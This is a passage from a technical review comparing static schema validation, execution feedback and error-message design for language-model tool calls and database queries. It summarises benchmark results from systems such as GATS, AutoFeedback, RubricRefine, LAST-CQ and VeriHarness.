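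A malformed call triggers an error message and a second attempt, but a valid call with an invented identifier triggers neither. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) concludes that constraints do harm when they "convert visible format failures into valid wrong decisions". In the accuracy formula given earlier, strict mode can raise the initial accuracy *A*, but a schema check's detection rate *d* is close to zero for the errors that remain. The next check therefore has to use information from outside the schema.

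### What running the call adds

When an application sends `get_stock_price(symbol="Apple Inc.")` to a real service, the service compares the value with its own list of companies and may return an error saying the symbol is unknown. The schema could not have revealed this, because it describes a symbol's format, not which symbols exist.

| Question | Static checker | Live call |
|---|---|---|
| Do the arguments have the right types? | Yes | Usually |
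| Does the record exist? | No | Often, though the reply may just be empty |
| Is the user logged in? | No | Yes, if the tool requires a login |
| Does the user have permission? | No | Yes, if the service enforces it |
| Has the application made too many requests? | No | Yes, if the service limits them |
| What do the current data say? | No | Yes |
| Is this what the user wanted? | No | Only if someone compares the result with the request |

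Some faults appear only when the code runs. *CYGNET* has the database plan each query without running it, which exposes syntax errors and most references to things that don't exist. According to Tomczak, planning still misses calls to procedures that don't exist and some parameters of the wrong type.

A live call can also supply facts for the next attempt. In the factory case described earlier, a tool that listed the stations would have returned the real identifier, `S4`, which the model could have used instead of the invented `BOND-1`.

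Calls that run successfully but return the wrong data are harder to detect. If the model guesses `APLE` instead of `AAPL`, the service returns a real price for a hotel company, and the reply may not look like an error. A database query that reads the wrong date from the right record fails in the same way.

Sun, Cai and Kok (2026), in *Talk Less, Verify More*, compared two ways of improving database queries by an older model, CodeLlama 7B. With execution feedback, the system ran the query and returned the result. With back-translation, GPT-3.5 translated the query back into a question and judged whether it matched the user's. On the Spider test, accuracy was 44.3% for the baseline, 46.5% with execution feedback and 46.0% with back-translation. These differences are too small to mean much with 400 questions. On the harder Bird test, the figures were 10.3%, 15.0% and 12.3%, so most answers were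 wrong even with execution feedback. All three methods discarded queries that wouldn't run, which left fewer obvious errors for execution to expose.

A failed call may not show what went wrong either. OpenAI lets developers return anything as a tool's result, including a bare error code, and the model has to interpret it. The route-planning service's code 20000, described earlier, was of little use until *AutoFeedback* looked up its meaning.

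### The price of live trials

Each live attempt takes time and may cost money. Zhang and colleagues point to services that charge fees or limit the number of requests. A failed database query also uses computing power while the database parses and plans it, and Tomczak notes that a cloud customer may pay for that computing power and get no result.

Retrying a call can also repeat an action that already succeeded. If a booking service reserves a seat but its reply gets lost, the application may send the call again and book a second seat. Other actions are hard to reverse after a single mistake. Zhang and colleagues mention posting private content, deleting files, sending emails and placing orders.

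When the tool is a database, testing the query on a copy can remove much of the risk. *CYGNET* builds a small mirror of the real database, runs the query there and undoes any changes. Checking a query takes a median of 5.6 milliseconds. Because the mirror contains only one dummy record of each kind, the check can show that a query will run, but not whether a particular customer exists or whether the answer makes sense.

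### Gecko's simulated execution

Gecko extends the idea to tools that have no copy by simulating them from their schemas. A model can then test a whole plan before it calls any real tool. GATS, the method that uses Gecko, works as follows.

1. The planning model writes a call. Fixed rules check it against the schema, and a second language model checks the values against the descriptions. If either check fails, the planning model receives an error message.
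2. If the call passes, a language model makes up a reply in the tool's format that fits the earlier replies.
3. A language model updates a written record of the task's state. After a call that removes one apple, "apples in cart: 3" becomes "apples in cart: 2".
4. When the plan is complete, a judging model turns the user's request into a checklist and compares it with the state. If something is missing, the planning model receives that feedback and starts again from the original state.
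5. Once a plan passes, the model carries out the task with the real tools and the plan as guidance. If no plan passes within the retry limit, the model works without guidance.

In one example, a user wanted a folder called `temp` inside another called `document`, and the first plan put the two side by side. The judging model found the mistake by comparing the simulated folders with the request.

Zhang and colleagues tested the argument check on calls that GPT-4o wrote for one part of BFCL. Human annotators sorted the wrong calls into syntactic errors, which violate the schema, and semantic errors, which follow the schema but contain an unsuitable value, such as "Apple Inc."

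| Model checking the arguments | Correct calls accepted | Syntactic errors detected | Semantic errors detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 63% |

The 100% for syntactic errors is unsurprising, since fixed rules can find them. But roughly a third of semantic errors pass, and a much stronger model catches only slightly more. The checking model is told to accept a value if it is uncertain, which probably helps explain why it raised no false alarms and may also explain some of the errors it missed.

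Judging a whole task is less reliable. With replies from real tools, the judging model recognised 96.7% of successful solutions and 87.5% of failed ones. Simulated replies lowered its accuracy on successful solutions to 91.3% but didn't change its accuracy on failed ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested GATS on BFCL version 3 and on τ²-bench, in which a model serves simulated retail and airline customers under a company's rules. Every model in the table improved.

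| Model | BFCLv3, alone | BFCLv3, with GATS | τ²-bench, alone | τ²-bench, with GATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.9% | 84.6% | 54.2% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5 | 61.9% | 66.1% | 72.3% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 80.0% | 85.2% | 78.8% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% | 81.1% | 85.5% | 87.9% |

GATS raised GPT-4o's BFCL average, which combines several abilities, by 7.7 points. About 3.7 of those points come from longer tasks with several turns, and only about 1.4 come from better calls in single-turn tasks. Another 2.6 come from requests for which no tool is suitable, where the model should make no call. On the version of these requests drawn from real use, GPT-4o's score rose from 78.5% to 93.4%. GATS therefore improved the model's decisions about whether to call a tool, which constrained decoding can make worse.

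Zhang and colleagues removed one component at a time and retested GPT-4o on BFCL's basic multi-turn tasks to see which components produced the benefit.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 61.0% |
| Full system | 72.0% |
| Without argument validation | 70.5% |
| Without the record of the task's state | 68.0% |
| Without task feedback | 61.5% |

Without task feedback, almost the entire gain disappears. Removing argument validation, including both the fixed rules and the language model's check, reduces the gain by only 1.5 points, or three tasks out of 200. GPT-4o may have made few argument errors, so a weaker model could benefit more from validation.

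The errors that GATS corrected support this reading. Zhang and colleagues examined 47 tasks that models failed alone but completed with GATS. Of the 28 multi-turn cases, 16 involved incomplete plans, 12 wrong arguments and 9 the wrong tool, with some overlap. Of the 19 single-turn cases, 10 involved missing or extra calls and 7 incorrect values. Only two involved a missing parameter, which a schema check can detect easily.

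If the judging model's error rates held throughout the multi-turn test, the formula implies that GPT-4o repaired roughly a third to a half of the failures that the judge flagged. The share depends on how many good plans GPT-4o broke after the judge wrongly flagged them.

GATS also beat methods that had the model criticise its own work or try several times, including best-of-three selection and majority voting over five attempts.

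| Method | BFCLv3 multi-turn, GPT-4o | Real tool calls per task | τ²-bench airline, GPT-5 mini | Real tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 61.0% | 7.3 | 57.0% | 6.7 |
| Reflexion | 63.5% | 8.1 | 60.0% | 6.6 |
| Self-Refine | 64.5% | 16.2 | 59.0% | 23.9 |
| Best-of-three | 63.0% | 14.0 | 58.5% | 13.8 |
| Majority voting | 66.0% | 8.7 | 59.0% | 6.6 |
| GATS | 72.0% | 6.7 | 65.0% | 7.8 |

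On the airline tasks, GATS gained eight points with about one extra real call per task, while Self-Refine gained two points and more than tripled the number of real calls. GATS still used about three times as much text as the airline model alone, and 3.6 times as much as GPT-4o alone on BFCL. Voting used slightly more text than GATS in both tests, so extra computation alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The airline result is less certain than the BFCL one because it comes from only 50 tasks, each run four times.

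The same model mostly serves as planner, simulator and judge, so the result may seem to conflict with the weak record of unaided self-correction. Part of the explanation may be that Gecko divides the review into smaller questions, such as what a call changed and whether each checklist item is complete. When Zhang and colleagues combined all of Gecko's functions in a single prompt, accuracy fell below that of the model alone, to 58.0% on BFCL and 53.5% on the airline tasks. On BFCL, GATS also gets some outside facts, because real tools update the state after each turn.

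On simple single-call tasks, allowing up to three retries raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 92.25% to 96.5%. Most of the improvement came from the first retry. The average time per task rose from 7.5 to 18.1 seconds, and the average cost rose from about 1.0 to 2.6 cents.

**Hidden data.** Simulation works less well when the right action depends on a database that the simulator can't see. In τ²-bench, these hidden data include customers' orders and the available flights. For the main results on that test, Zhang and colleagues therefore let the planning model read from the real database and simulated only the tools that change it. They also tried simulating everything:

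| GPT-5 mini on τ²-bench | Retail | Airline | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 73.5% | 57.0% | 65.3% |
| GATS, everything simulated | 75.2% | 59.5% | 67.4% |
| GATS, real reading and simulated changes | 78.5% | 65.0% | 71.8% |

Full simulation produced only about a third of the gain. The rest depended on real data, which is consistent with live calls being useful for establishing facts. Live calls that only read data can provide those facts without risking a wrong booking or refund, although they can still take time and cost money. Zhang and colleagues consider Gecko unsuitable for tools that depend on specialised hidden knowledge or rapidly changing systems, and it does not yet support tools that return video or other non-text output.

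Full simulation can also hide an invented value. Gecko's instructions tell the simulating model to make up realistic data when a requested record is absent, instead of reporting it missing. If the argument check accepted `BOND-1`, the simulator could return plausible defect figures for a station identifier that does not exist, whereas the real database returned zero rows.

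## Which helps more when both are tried on the same tasks?

Execution feedback usually helps somewhat more than static validation, and using both generally helps most. In direct comparisons, execution feedback led by about one to five percentage points with OpenAI's models. Static checks did better with one much weaker model, whose calls often failed before they could reach a service. Both kinds of check miss many calls that run normally but do the wrong thing. In one experiment, a check that also considered the user's request did better than either.

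### AutoFeedback's two loops

Liu and colleagues built *AutoFeedback* in 2024 with one loop for static feedback and another for execution feedback. They tested each loop alone and both together. The models are old (the strongest was GPT-4 Turbo), but few later experiments separate the two kinds of feedback so clearly.

The static loop starts with a retriever, a small language model that compares the user's request with the description of every tool and picks the tool whose description is closest in meaning. A program then examines the call in a fixed order and stops at the first error:

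| Code | Question |
|---|---|
| E1 | Does the output contain a call that a program can parse? |
| E2 | Does the call name the tool that the retriever picked? |
| E3 | Does the documentation list every parameter in the call? |
| E4 | Is each value of the documented type? |

For a wrong name (E2 or E3), the program also looks for the cause. The model may have used the name of another real tool, written the right name in the wrong style (`user_login` for `userLogin`) or invented a name. In one example, a user asked how much aspirin was left, and the model called `find_aspirin_number`, which did not exist, instead of `list_medicines`. If an invented name is close enough in meaning to a real one, the program suggests the real one to the model.

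The message template contains a statement that the call has an error, a quotation of the faulty part, the causes the program has already ruled out, the likely cause with a suggested fix, and a request for a new call.

The execution loop, which Liu and colleagues call dynamic feedback, begins after the application sends the call. If the response does not meet the user's need, a search program looks in the documentation for an explanation, such as the meaning of the route-planning service's code 20000. The model receives the response, the explanation and a record of its earlier attempts, then writes out its reasoning before trying again. The experiments allowed up to three rounds of static feedback and up to two of execution feedback.

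### AutoFeedback's results

The main test, ToolAlpaca-single, has 116 tasks, each of which needs only one call to a real service. The table gives the share of tasks that each model completed. ToolAlpaca 7B has the same design as Llama 2 7B but extra training in tool use.

| Model | No feedback | Static | Execution | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.5% | 64.7% | 57.8% | 75.0% |
| ToolAlpaca 7B | 69.0% | 77.6% | 79.3% | 87.9% |
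| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70.7% | 87.1% | 90.5% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84.5% | 90.5% | 95.7% | 100% |

Execution feedback beat static feedback by four tasks for GPT-3.5 and by six for GPT-4 Turbo, but static feedback was ahead by eight for Llama 2. Llama 2 often wrote calls that a program could not parse, or got the format of a tool's name wrong. This probably explains the difference, because a service can't return much feedback about a call that never reaches it.

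Static and execution feedback gave more similar gains on a second test, ToolAlpaca-mix, where some of the 134 tasks need several calls. GPT-3.5 rose from 73.9% to 85.1% with static feedback and to 87.3% with execution feedback. GPT-4 Turbo rose from 75.4% to 87.3% with static feedback and to 88.1% with execution feedback. With both kinds of feedback, GPT-3.5 reached 94.0% and GPT-4 Turbo reached 96.3%.

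The feedback loops added few tokens. On ToolAlpaca-single, GPT-3.5 used an average of 919 tokens per task without feedback, 991 with execution feedback alone and 970 with both execution and static feedback. Adding the static loop reduced token use, presumably because it caught some errors that would otherwise have led to a failed call and a longer exchange.

**Static feedback against vaguer feedback.** A third test, API-Bank, has no live services, so Liu and colleagues could run only the static loop. They compared it with two other methods on GPT-3.5:

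| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No feedback | 62.5% |
| Only "success" or "failure" (Reflexion) | 76.4% |
| A prompt to find its own errors | 78.4% |
| The broad error type, E1 to E4 | 81.0% |
| The full static message | 83.6% |

Accuracy rose as the feedback became more specific, but the middle rows are harder to interpret. There was no live service, so the verdict of success or failure presumably came from the answer key, which would make it an oracle signal. The self-review prompt raised accuracy by 16 points, far more than unaided self-correction usually does, but that method also uses worked examples, which may account for part of the gain.

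After full static feedback, 16.4% of the calls were still wrong. Nearly 90% of these errors involved a wrong value (E4), which a type check often misses. Unparseable calls and wrong tool names each made up less than 1% of all calls.

Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge whether the calls on ToolAlpaca-mix matched the standard solution. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 85.1% to 92.5% with static feedback but only to 85.8% with execution feedback. Llama 2 showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that static feedback helps a model choose the best tool, while execution feedback helps it finish the task in any way that works. GPT-3.5 doesn't fit this account well, since execution feedback raised its score from 79.1% to 87.3%, almost as much as static feedback did. Where the pattern holds, a model given execution feedback may make several unnecessary calls before completing a task, which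 matters most when calls cost money or change records.

### Do the two sources catch different errors?

If the two loops fixed the same errors, there would be little reason to run both. The results on ToolAlpaca-single allow a rough test. GPT-3.5 alone failed 29.3% of the tasks. Static feedback left 44% of those failures in place and execution feedback left 32%. If the loops worked independently, execution feedback would fix the same share of failures whether or not static feedback had already run. The failure rate with both would then be

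**29.3% × 0.44 × 0.32 ≈ 4.2%**

The observed rate was 2.6%. In whole tasks, independence predicts about five failures and GPT-3.5 had three. If execution feedback had already fixed everything that static feedback could fix, eleven failures would have remained. The same calculation for all four models gives:

| Model | Failures alone | After static | After execution | After both, predicted | After both, observed |
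|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 76 | 41 | 49 | 26.4 | 29 |
| ToolAlpaca 7B | 36 | 26 | 24 | 17.3 | 14 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 15 | 11 | 4.9 | 3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18 | 11 | 5 | 3.1 | 0 |

Each source therefore fixes a good number of failures that the other leaves. The results don't show that the two tend to fix different kinds of error, because the gaps between prediction and observation are only two or three tasks, and Llama 2's gap goes the other way. The combined system also had up to five rounds of feedback, so some of its advantage may come from extra attempts. These totals can't show which tasks each loop fixed, or whether either loop broke calls that had been correct.

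In one case, neither loop corrected the mistake. A user wanted the yen's average exchange rate in July, and GPT-4 Turbo repeatedly called `latest_get`, which returns the current rate. The retriever had picked the same tool, so the static check found no error. The service returned a success code for every call, so there was no error message to explain. The model learned each time that the user was not satisfied, but it never switched to `timeseries_get`, the tool for past rates, so a person had to step in.

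### Why AutoFeedback's comparison is uneven

The static loop in *AutoFeedback* also flags when the model's choice of tool differs from the retriever's, whereas an ordinary schema validator accepts any real tool with suitable arguments. In Liu and colleagues' analysis of uncorrected calls, the main error was choosing the wrong real tool, which a schema check would have missed. The static scores therefore probably overstate what schema validation alone would achieve.

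The execution loop has a different advantage: it continues until the response meets the user's need, so the model gets another chance even when the service returned a normal-looking answer. A user in a conversation can judge whether the need has been met, but for an unattended program that judgment is the same kind of oracle signal that inflated the early results on self-correction. When the researchers removed the search through the documentation, execution feedback still raised GPT-3.5 from 70.7% to 84.5%, about 70% of its full gain. They did not measure how much of this improvement came from the service's response and how much from the judgment.

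The static loop also had three rounds, while the execution loop had two. GPT-4 judged the results, and three human experts rescored some of them. For GPT-3.5 with both loops, the experts' average was 96.8%, close to the 97.4% GPT-4 gave. For GPT-4 Turbo, the experts gave 98.9% and GPT-4 gave 100%. GPT-4 thus seems to be a reasonably accurate judge, but some of the other biases favor the static loop and others favor execution. A lead of four to six tasks is too small to show which source of feedback is better when neither has extra help.

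### Programs that call several tools

LeVine, Evers and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner comparison in *RubricRefine*. The model writes a short Python program that calls several tools and passes results between them, rather than writing one call at a time. The benchmark, M3ToolEval, has 48 tasks, such as planning a trip or decoding a message, and a program succeeds if it returns the right final answer. Each method had up to five rounds, and the researchers ran every test ten times.

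Their static checker parses the program and compares each call with the tool's documentation. It looks for missing arguments, undocumented argument names and similar faults, but it doesn't check argument values or whether the tool suits the task. With execution feedback, the program runs, and if it crashes, the model gets another attempt. Unlike *AutoFeedback*, this loop doesn't check whether the answer was right.

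| Method | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o | o3-mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 64% | 67% | 66% | 65% |
| Unaided review (Self-Refine) | 60% | 62% | 60% | 60% |
| Static feedback | 71% | 72% | 73% | 70% |
| Execution feedback | 75% | 73% | 75% | 75% |
| RubricRefine | 86% | 86% | 85% | 85% |

On average, static feedback added six points and execution feedback added nine, while unaided review subtracted five. The one-point difference between static and execution feedback for GPT-4o is too small to be meaningful, but execution feedback helped more than static feedback for the other three models. Static feedback therefore provided about two-thirds of the benefit of execution feedback without running the tool calls.

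The static checker was much worse at choosing between programs. When it picked the attempt with the highest static score out of five, accuracy was between 54% and 57%, lower than with a single attempt. A program that follows the documentation more closely isn't necessarily more likely to give the right answer.

LeVine and colleagues did not report static feedback for the other three models, whose results with unaided review were less uniform. Gemma 4 26B rose from 50% to 71% with unaided review but only to 65% with execution feedback. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the usual pattern, falling from 74% to 71% with unaided review and rising to 79% with execution feedback.

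The last row of the table is from RubricRefine, which uses a different kind of check before execution. A language model turns the user's request and the tools' documentation into a checklist for that task, then grades the program against each item and revises it. In one case, a program passed `-pool` to a hotel-booking tool to avoid hotels with a pool. The tool had no such option, but the call would have run without an error. The model caught the mistake using the checklist, and the revised program filtered the hotels after the call.

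This method beat execution feedback by 10 to 13 points on the four OpenAI models without running the program. With a fixed general checklist instead of one written for each task, accuracy fell to between 75% and 80%, still far above unaided review. The benefit seems to come from breaking the review into specific questions, including some about the request itself. Gecko divides up its checks in a similar way.

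Such a check is slower and uses more tokens. With GPT-4.1, RubricRefine took 30 seconds and about 28,000 tokens per task, compared with 3 seconds and 2,500 tokens for execution feedback. It also needs dependencies between calls to check. The largest gains came in travel planning, where each call depends on earlier results, while the OpenAI models gained almost nothing on a task that mostly required arithmetic.

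LeVine and colleagues also tested whether checking code before running it still helps when the model can see live results. On AppWorld, a simulated set of nine applications with 457 tools, a model could act up to eight times and learn from each result. Extra turns helped considerably, but models that also checked each piece of code first stayed ahead from the third turn onwards. This supports *AutoFeedback*'s finding that checks before execution and feedback from execution work better together, although the check here was RubricRefine, not a schema validator.

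### LAST-CQ and database queries

The largest of these comparisons uses database queries. Prokopiou, Aidinis and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?*, tested six models on 2,471 questions with live databases. The models wrote queries in Cypher, a language for databases that store records and the named links between them. The system, LAST-CQ, works as follows:

1. The model writes a query from the question and the database's schema.
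2. The database plans the query to expose errors, then runs it with a limit of one row to see whether it returns anything.
3. If the query passes, the system uses no further model calls. If it fails, a program compares the query with the schema, and a language model turns any violations into a hint.
4. The model rewrites the query. Steps 2 to 4 can repeat once.
5. If the final query still returns nothing, the model receives six fixed suggestions, such as ignoring capital letters, and rewrites it once more.

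A second version has the schema but no access to the database, so it can only check queries statically. The table gives each version's score, which measures how much the text of the returned results overlaps with the correct results (1 is a perfect match).

| Model | Single attempt | Schema checks only | With live database |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.418 | 0.443 | 0.438 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.402 | 0.406 | 0.435 |
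| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.474 | 0.473 | 0.482 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.410 | 0.416 | 0.426 |
| GPT-4o | 0.527 | 0.514 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.521 | 0.516 | 0.515 |
| Average | 0.459 | 0.461 | 0.473 |

Static schema checks alone raised the average score by about 0.5%, and the same checks combined with execution on a live database raised it by 3.1%.

Schema checks slightly lowered the scores of the two strongest models, GPT-4o (by 2.5%) and DeepSeek-V3 (by 1.1%). Prokopiou and colleagues attribute this to the system rewriting queries that were already good, which it did without evidence from the database. In the accuracy formula, this is the loss from false alarms, which grows with the share of first attempts that are right.

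Most of the differences for individual models are uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals extend about 0.015 on either side of each score and four of the single-attempt scores come from an earlier paper. LAST-CQ also rewrites the schema into its own format, which led DeepSeek-V3 to write different queries before any correction.

### Which part of the loop produces the gain?

Prokopiou and colleagues then changed one part of the live system at a time.

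They estimated the value of correction in two ways. The first, a comparison with a single attempt, gives the 3.1% above. For the second, they took the live system's results and scored every corrected query as zero, assuming that a failed query is worth nothing. By that estimate, correction raised the average by 12.3%, and by 80.7% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, which failed on nearly half of its first attempts. The true value probably lies between the two estimates, nearer the lower one for strong models.

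The researchers next replaced the hints written by a language model with the database's own error text. They kept the same checks and retry limits and reran all 1,917 cases in which the system had corrected a query. With the hints, 20.9% of the corrected queries returned almost exactly the right results, compared with 19.9% with the raw errors. Across the whole test, the average score was 0.4729 with the hints and 0.4718 with the raw errors.

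Even that small lead depends on how the benchmark scores questions whose correct result is empty. A query that returns anything for such a question is wrong, but the benchmark gives it full marks. Without those 230 cases, scores were slightly higher with raw errors (0.365) than with hints (0.350). On 214 queries with full results kept from both versions, the researchers could rule out anything more than a modest advantage for the hints.

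Tomczak found a larger difference between kinds of error message. In tests with *CYGNET*, models repaired an average of 75.1% of broken queries when given the raw error and 87.6% when given the same error in prose. But a repair counted if the new query passed validation, whether or not it answered the question. Better messages may therefore produce more valid queries without many more right answers.

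Finally, the researchers replaced the correction loop with sampling. The model wrote up to three independent queries, and they kept the first that returned any data. This lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.527 for a single attempt to 0.467, and GPT-4o mini's from 0.418 to 0.373, whereas the correction loop had raised both scores.

This is weak evidence against sampling in general. To get varied queries, the researchers had to make the models' word choice more random, which can cause errors. The system also stopped at the first query that returned data, so it tried an average of only 1.16 of the three allowed queries per question with GPT-4o and 1.37 with GPT-4o mini. The lower scores therefore mainly reflect more random first attempts. A system that ran all three queries and compared their results might do better.

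Prokopiou and colleagues conclude that developers should put more effort into detecting failures and triggering a retry than into elaborate hints. Their experiment doesn't include a blind retry, in which the model learns only that the query failed, so it can't show whether the model needs the error text. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) provides some evidence from ordinary programming. Models repaired 94% of Java programs with compilation errors after seeing the compiler's messages, and 92% after what the paper calls simple feedback. For logic errors, they repaired 86% after simple feedback and 82% after seeing test results. These differences are too small to show which kind of feedback works better. Every program in the test was faulty, so the results also don't measure the harm that false alarms could do.

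### What counts as a recovered query

LAST-CQ recovered 91.7% of failed queries, averaged across the models, but "recovered" means only that the corrected query returned some data. About a fifth of the corrected queries returned almost exactly the right results, according to the exact-match figures.

Some of the others may still have answered the question in a different form. One of the researchers labelled 122 corrected queries without seeing the automatic judge's verdicts and found 57 correct, 23 partly correct and 42 wrong. Roughly a third of these "recoveries" had therefore turned a visible failure into a silent one. The sample covers only two models and relies on one person's judgement, but it is better evidence of correctness than the recovery rate.

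Recovery also depended on the type of error. Among the queries that the system tried to correct and whose error the researchers could classify, it recovered 88% of those that named something absent from the schema and 49% of those that failed while running. It recovered none of the 31 with pure syntax errors, even though a check can detect such errors with certainty.

All six models are now old, and newer models make fewer of the errors these checks detect. The average gain is therefore probably smaller today, at least for checks that test only form.

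### What real data add on newer models

Two papers used the same 2,348 questions from CypherBench, another test of Cypher queries. They tested different systems and models, so the results are not directly comparable, but the results do suggest how much depends on real data.

Checking queries against *CYGNET*'s dummy records and correcting the broken ones changed the accuracy of five Google models by between −0.01 and +1.35 percentage points. Tomczak attributes the small changes to the low rate of structural errors, which was 0.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.9% for Gemini 3 Flash. However, 19.3% of Gemma 4 26B's queries were broken, and correction raised its accuracy by only 0.04 points. Most of its repaired queries must have returned wrong answers, unless correction lost about as many right answers as it gained.

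In *CypherGuard*, Chen, Ozsoy and colleagues (2026) let the system run queries on the real databases. If a query returns nothing, the system first reverses the direction of the query's links and keeps the change if the query then returns data. Otherwise it looks up the values stored in the database and asks the model for a new query. In one example, a query for films from the "United States" found none because the database stored the country as "United States of America". The system found the stored name and gave it to the model. Neither a schema check nor a dummy database could have supplied that name.

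With all its parts, *CypherGuard* raised accuracy from 63.4% to 88.5% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 71.8% to 94.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Much of the gain came from better prompts, including worked examples and rules for avoiding common mistakes. When Chen and colleagues removed five parts one at a time from the GPT-5.4 mini version, accuracy fell most, by 10.8 points, without the loop that ran queries on the real database. It fell by 6.6 points without the worked examples and 4.4 without the rules. The researchers did not remove the automatic schema fixes separately, so this test can't rank static checks against execution.

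Empty results probably explain much of the gap between *CYGNET*'s gain and the effect of *CypherGuard*'s loop. An empty result from the real database often shows that the query is searching in the wrong place, but one from a dummy database means little.

Running a query on real data can still fail to reveal an error. A user asked how many countries Germany had diplomatic relations with, and the database stored each relationship twice, once in each direction. A query that ignored direction followed the schema and ran normally, but it counted every country twice. *CypherGuard* avoids this mistake by checking in advance which links the database stores in both directions. Most of its remaining errors are also queries that run but return the wrong rows.

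The same weakness affects ordinary tool calls. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), when a wrong argument that satisfied the schema reached a tool, models failed two-thirds of the tasks they would otherwise have solved. They rarely repeated the call with the right value. The paper recommends comparing each call's arguments with the request, for example by checking that the city or patient in the call is the one the user named.

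## What must the error message contain?

An error message helps most when it supplies a fact that the model can't find in its input or work out. Often that fact is which values or actions the tool would accept. When the model already has the information it needs, a raw error or even just "wrong" works about as well as a detailed explanation. This largely explains why detailed messages more than doubled success in some experiments and changed almost nothing in others.

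### The parts of a message

Suppose the database had rejected the factory query for station `BOND-1`, whose real identifier was `S4`, instead of returning an empty result. Its error message could have had five parts (the identifiers other than `S4` are invented):

| Part | Content in this case |
|---|---|
| That the call failed | "Error" |
| Where the fault is | The `station` argument |
| What the tool received | `BOND-1` |
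| Why the call failed | No station has this identifier |
| Valid alternatives | `S1`, `S2`, `S3`, `S4` |

The model's faulty call is still in its input, so repeating `BOND-1` adds no information. If the call has only one argument, the location adds none either. The list of stations does add information, because it exists only in the database.

Real messages often leave out what the model should write instead. Mehan (2026), in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, provoked 21 harmless failures on ten MCP servers, mostly by calling tools that did not exist or passing values of the wrong type. The message text identified the cause in 19 cases and the faulty tool or argument in 18, but it never provided everything needed to write a correct call. Mehan classified the messages alone, and the sample contained no timeouts or rate limits.

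Mehan also found that a short code for the cause of the error did not help two small models choose the right kind of response, such as correcting an argument or logging in. Llama 3.2 chose correctly in 42 of 105 trials without the code and 39 with it, while Qwen 3.5 0.8B chose correctly in 6 without it and 5 with it. When the message recommended the right response in a sentence, Llama chose it every time and Qwen chose it 30 times.

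### VeriHarness and the value of alternatives

In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) tested the parts of the error message separately in 50 small text games, each with three rooms, four objects and a two-step goal. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and the VeriHarness system ran it from the start of the game. If the game rejected a command, the model received an error message and wrote a new plan. It could write up to four plans in all, and only winning the game counted as success.

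In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the game rejected `open chest`. VeriHarness numbers commands from zero, which makes this command 1. The researchers compared four kinds of message:

| Message | Content for this failure |
|---|---|
| Raw diagnostic | "Command 1 is not admissible in the current game state." |
| Location and observation | An error label, the position `commands[1]` and the rejected command, in named fields |
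| Alternatives in prose | The position, the rejected command and 12 commands that the game would accept, in sentences |
| Alternatives in named fields | The same position, command and alternatives, plus the error label, in named fields |

When the error message gave the alternatives in named fields, the model's next plan won the game. The plan ended with `take spork from type 4 chest`, which was on the list of alternatives word for word. The model had written its first plan before any command ran, so it could not see which commands the game would accept after the move east.

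| Message | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, games won | Of these, on the first plan | Llama 3.1 8B, games won | Of these, on the first plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw diagnostic | 14 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Location and observation | 18 | 11 | 9 | 8 |
| Alternatives in prose | 35 | 9 | 29 | 6 |
| Alternatives in named fields | 36 | 9 | 29 | 7 |

These counts exclude games that Qwen won with its first plan, because it won them before seeing any error message. Qwen recovered 6 of 42 failed games with the raw diagnostic and 7 of 39 with the location and observation. With a list of alternative commands, it recovered 26 of 41 when the list was in prose and 27 of 41 when it was in named fields. Identifying the failed command therefore helped very little without the alternatives. The format of the list barely affected success, although Qwen needed fewer calls with named fields (130 in total, against 147 with prose).

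Listing the alternatives did not reveal the solution. Qwen still lost 15 games with the alternatives in prose, and only two of those ended with a command that the game rejected. In the other 13, Qwen could presumably have carried out the final plan, but the plan did not reach the goal.

**Extra retries.** On 15 of the games, Ray and Goyal also varied the maximum number of plans between four, six and eight. With the raw diagnostic, Qwen won four games at every limit and Llama won two. With the alternatives in named fields, Qwen went from 11 wins to 12, and Llama from 9 to 11. A raw diagnostic rules out one command without suggesting a better one, so each retry starts with almost the same information as the last. The models also always chose the most probable next token, which makes repetition more likely. But the raw diagnostic still led to fewer wins when word choice was slightly random.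 In three runs of the same 20 games, Qwen won five or six per run with the raw diagnostic and 14 to 16 with named fields.

**Errors the check misses.** Ray and Goyal also tried 15 tasks from HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. VeriHarness ran one visible test on each program and would have reported any failure to the model. Qwen's first program passed that test on all 15 tasks, so VeriHarness never sent an error message. One program was wrong, but only a hidden test revealed it. The score was therefore 14 out of 15 with every kind of message. In the accuracy formula, the detection rate *d* was zero, so a better repair rate *r* could not raise accuracy.

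*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) found a similar pattern when the fault lay in a tool's result, not in the model's call. In ToolMaze, a test of recovery from tool failures, some tools return wrong data in the expected format. When a program detected a suspicious result, it added a warning and a list of tools the model could use to recover. Task completion rose from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. Without the list, the warning brought no measurable gain. A general caution worked about as well as an exact description of the fault.

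### Self-reflective APIs: messages that contain the fix

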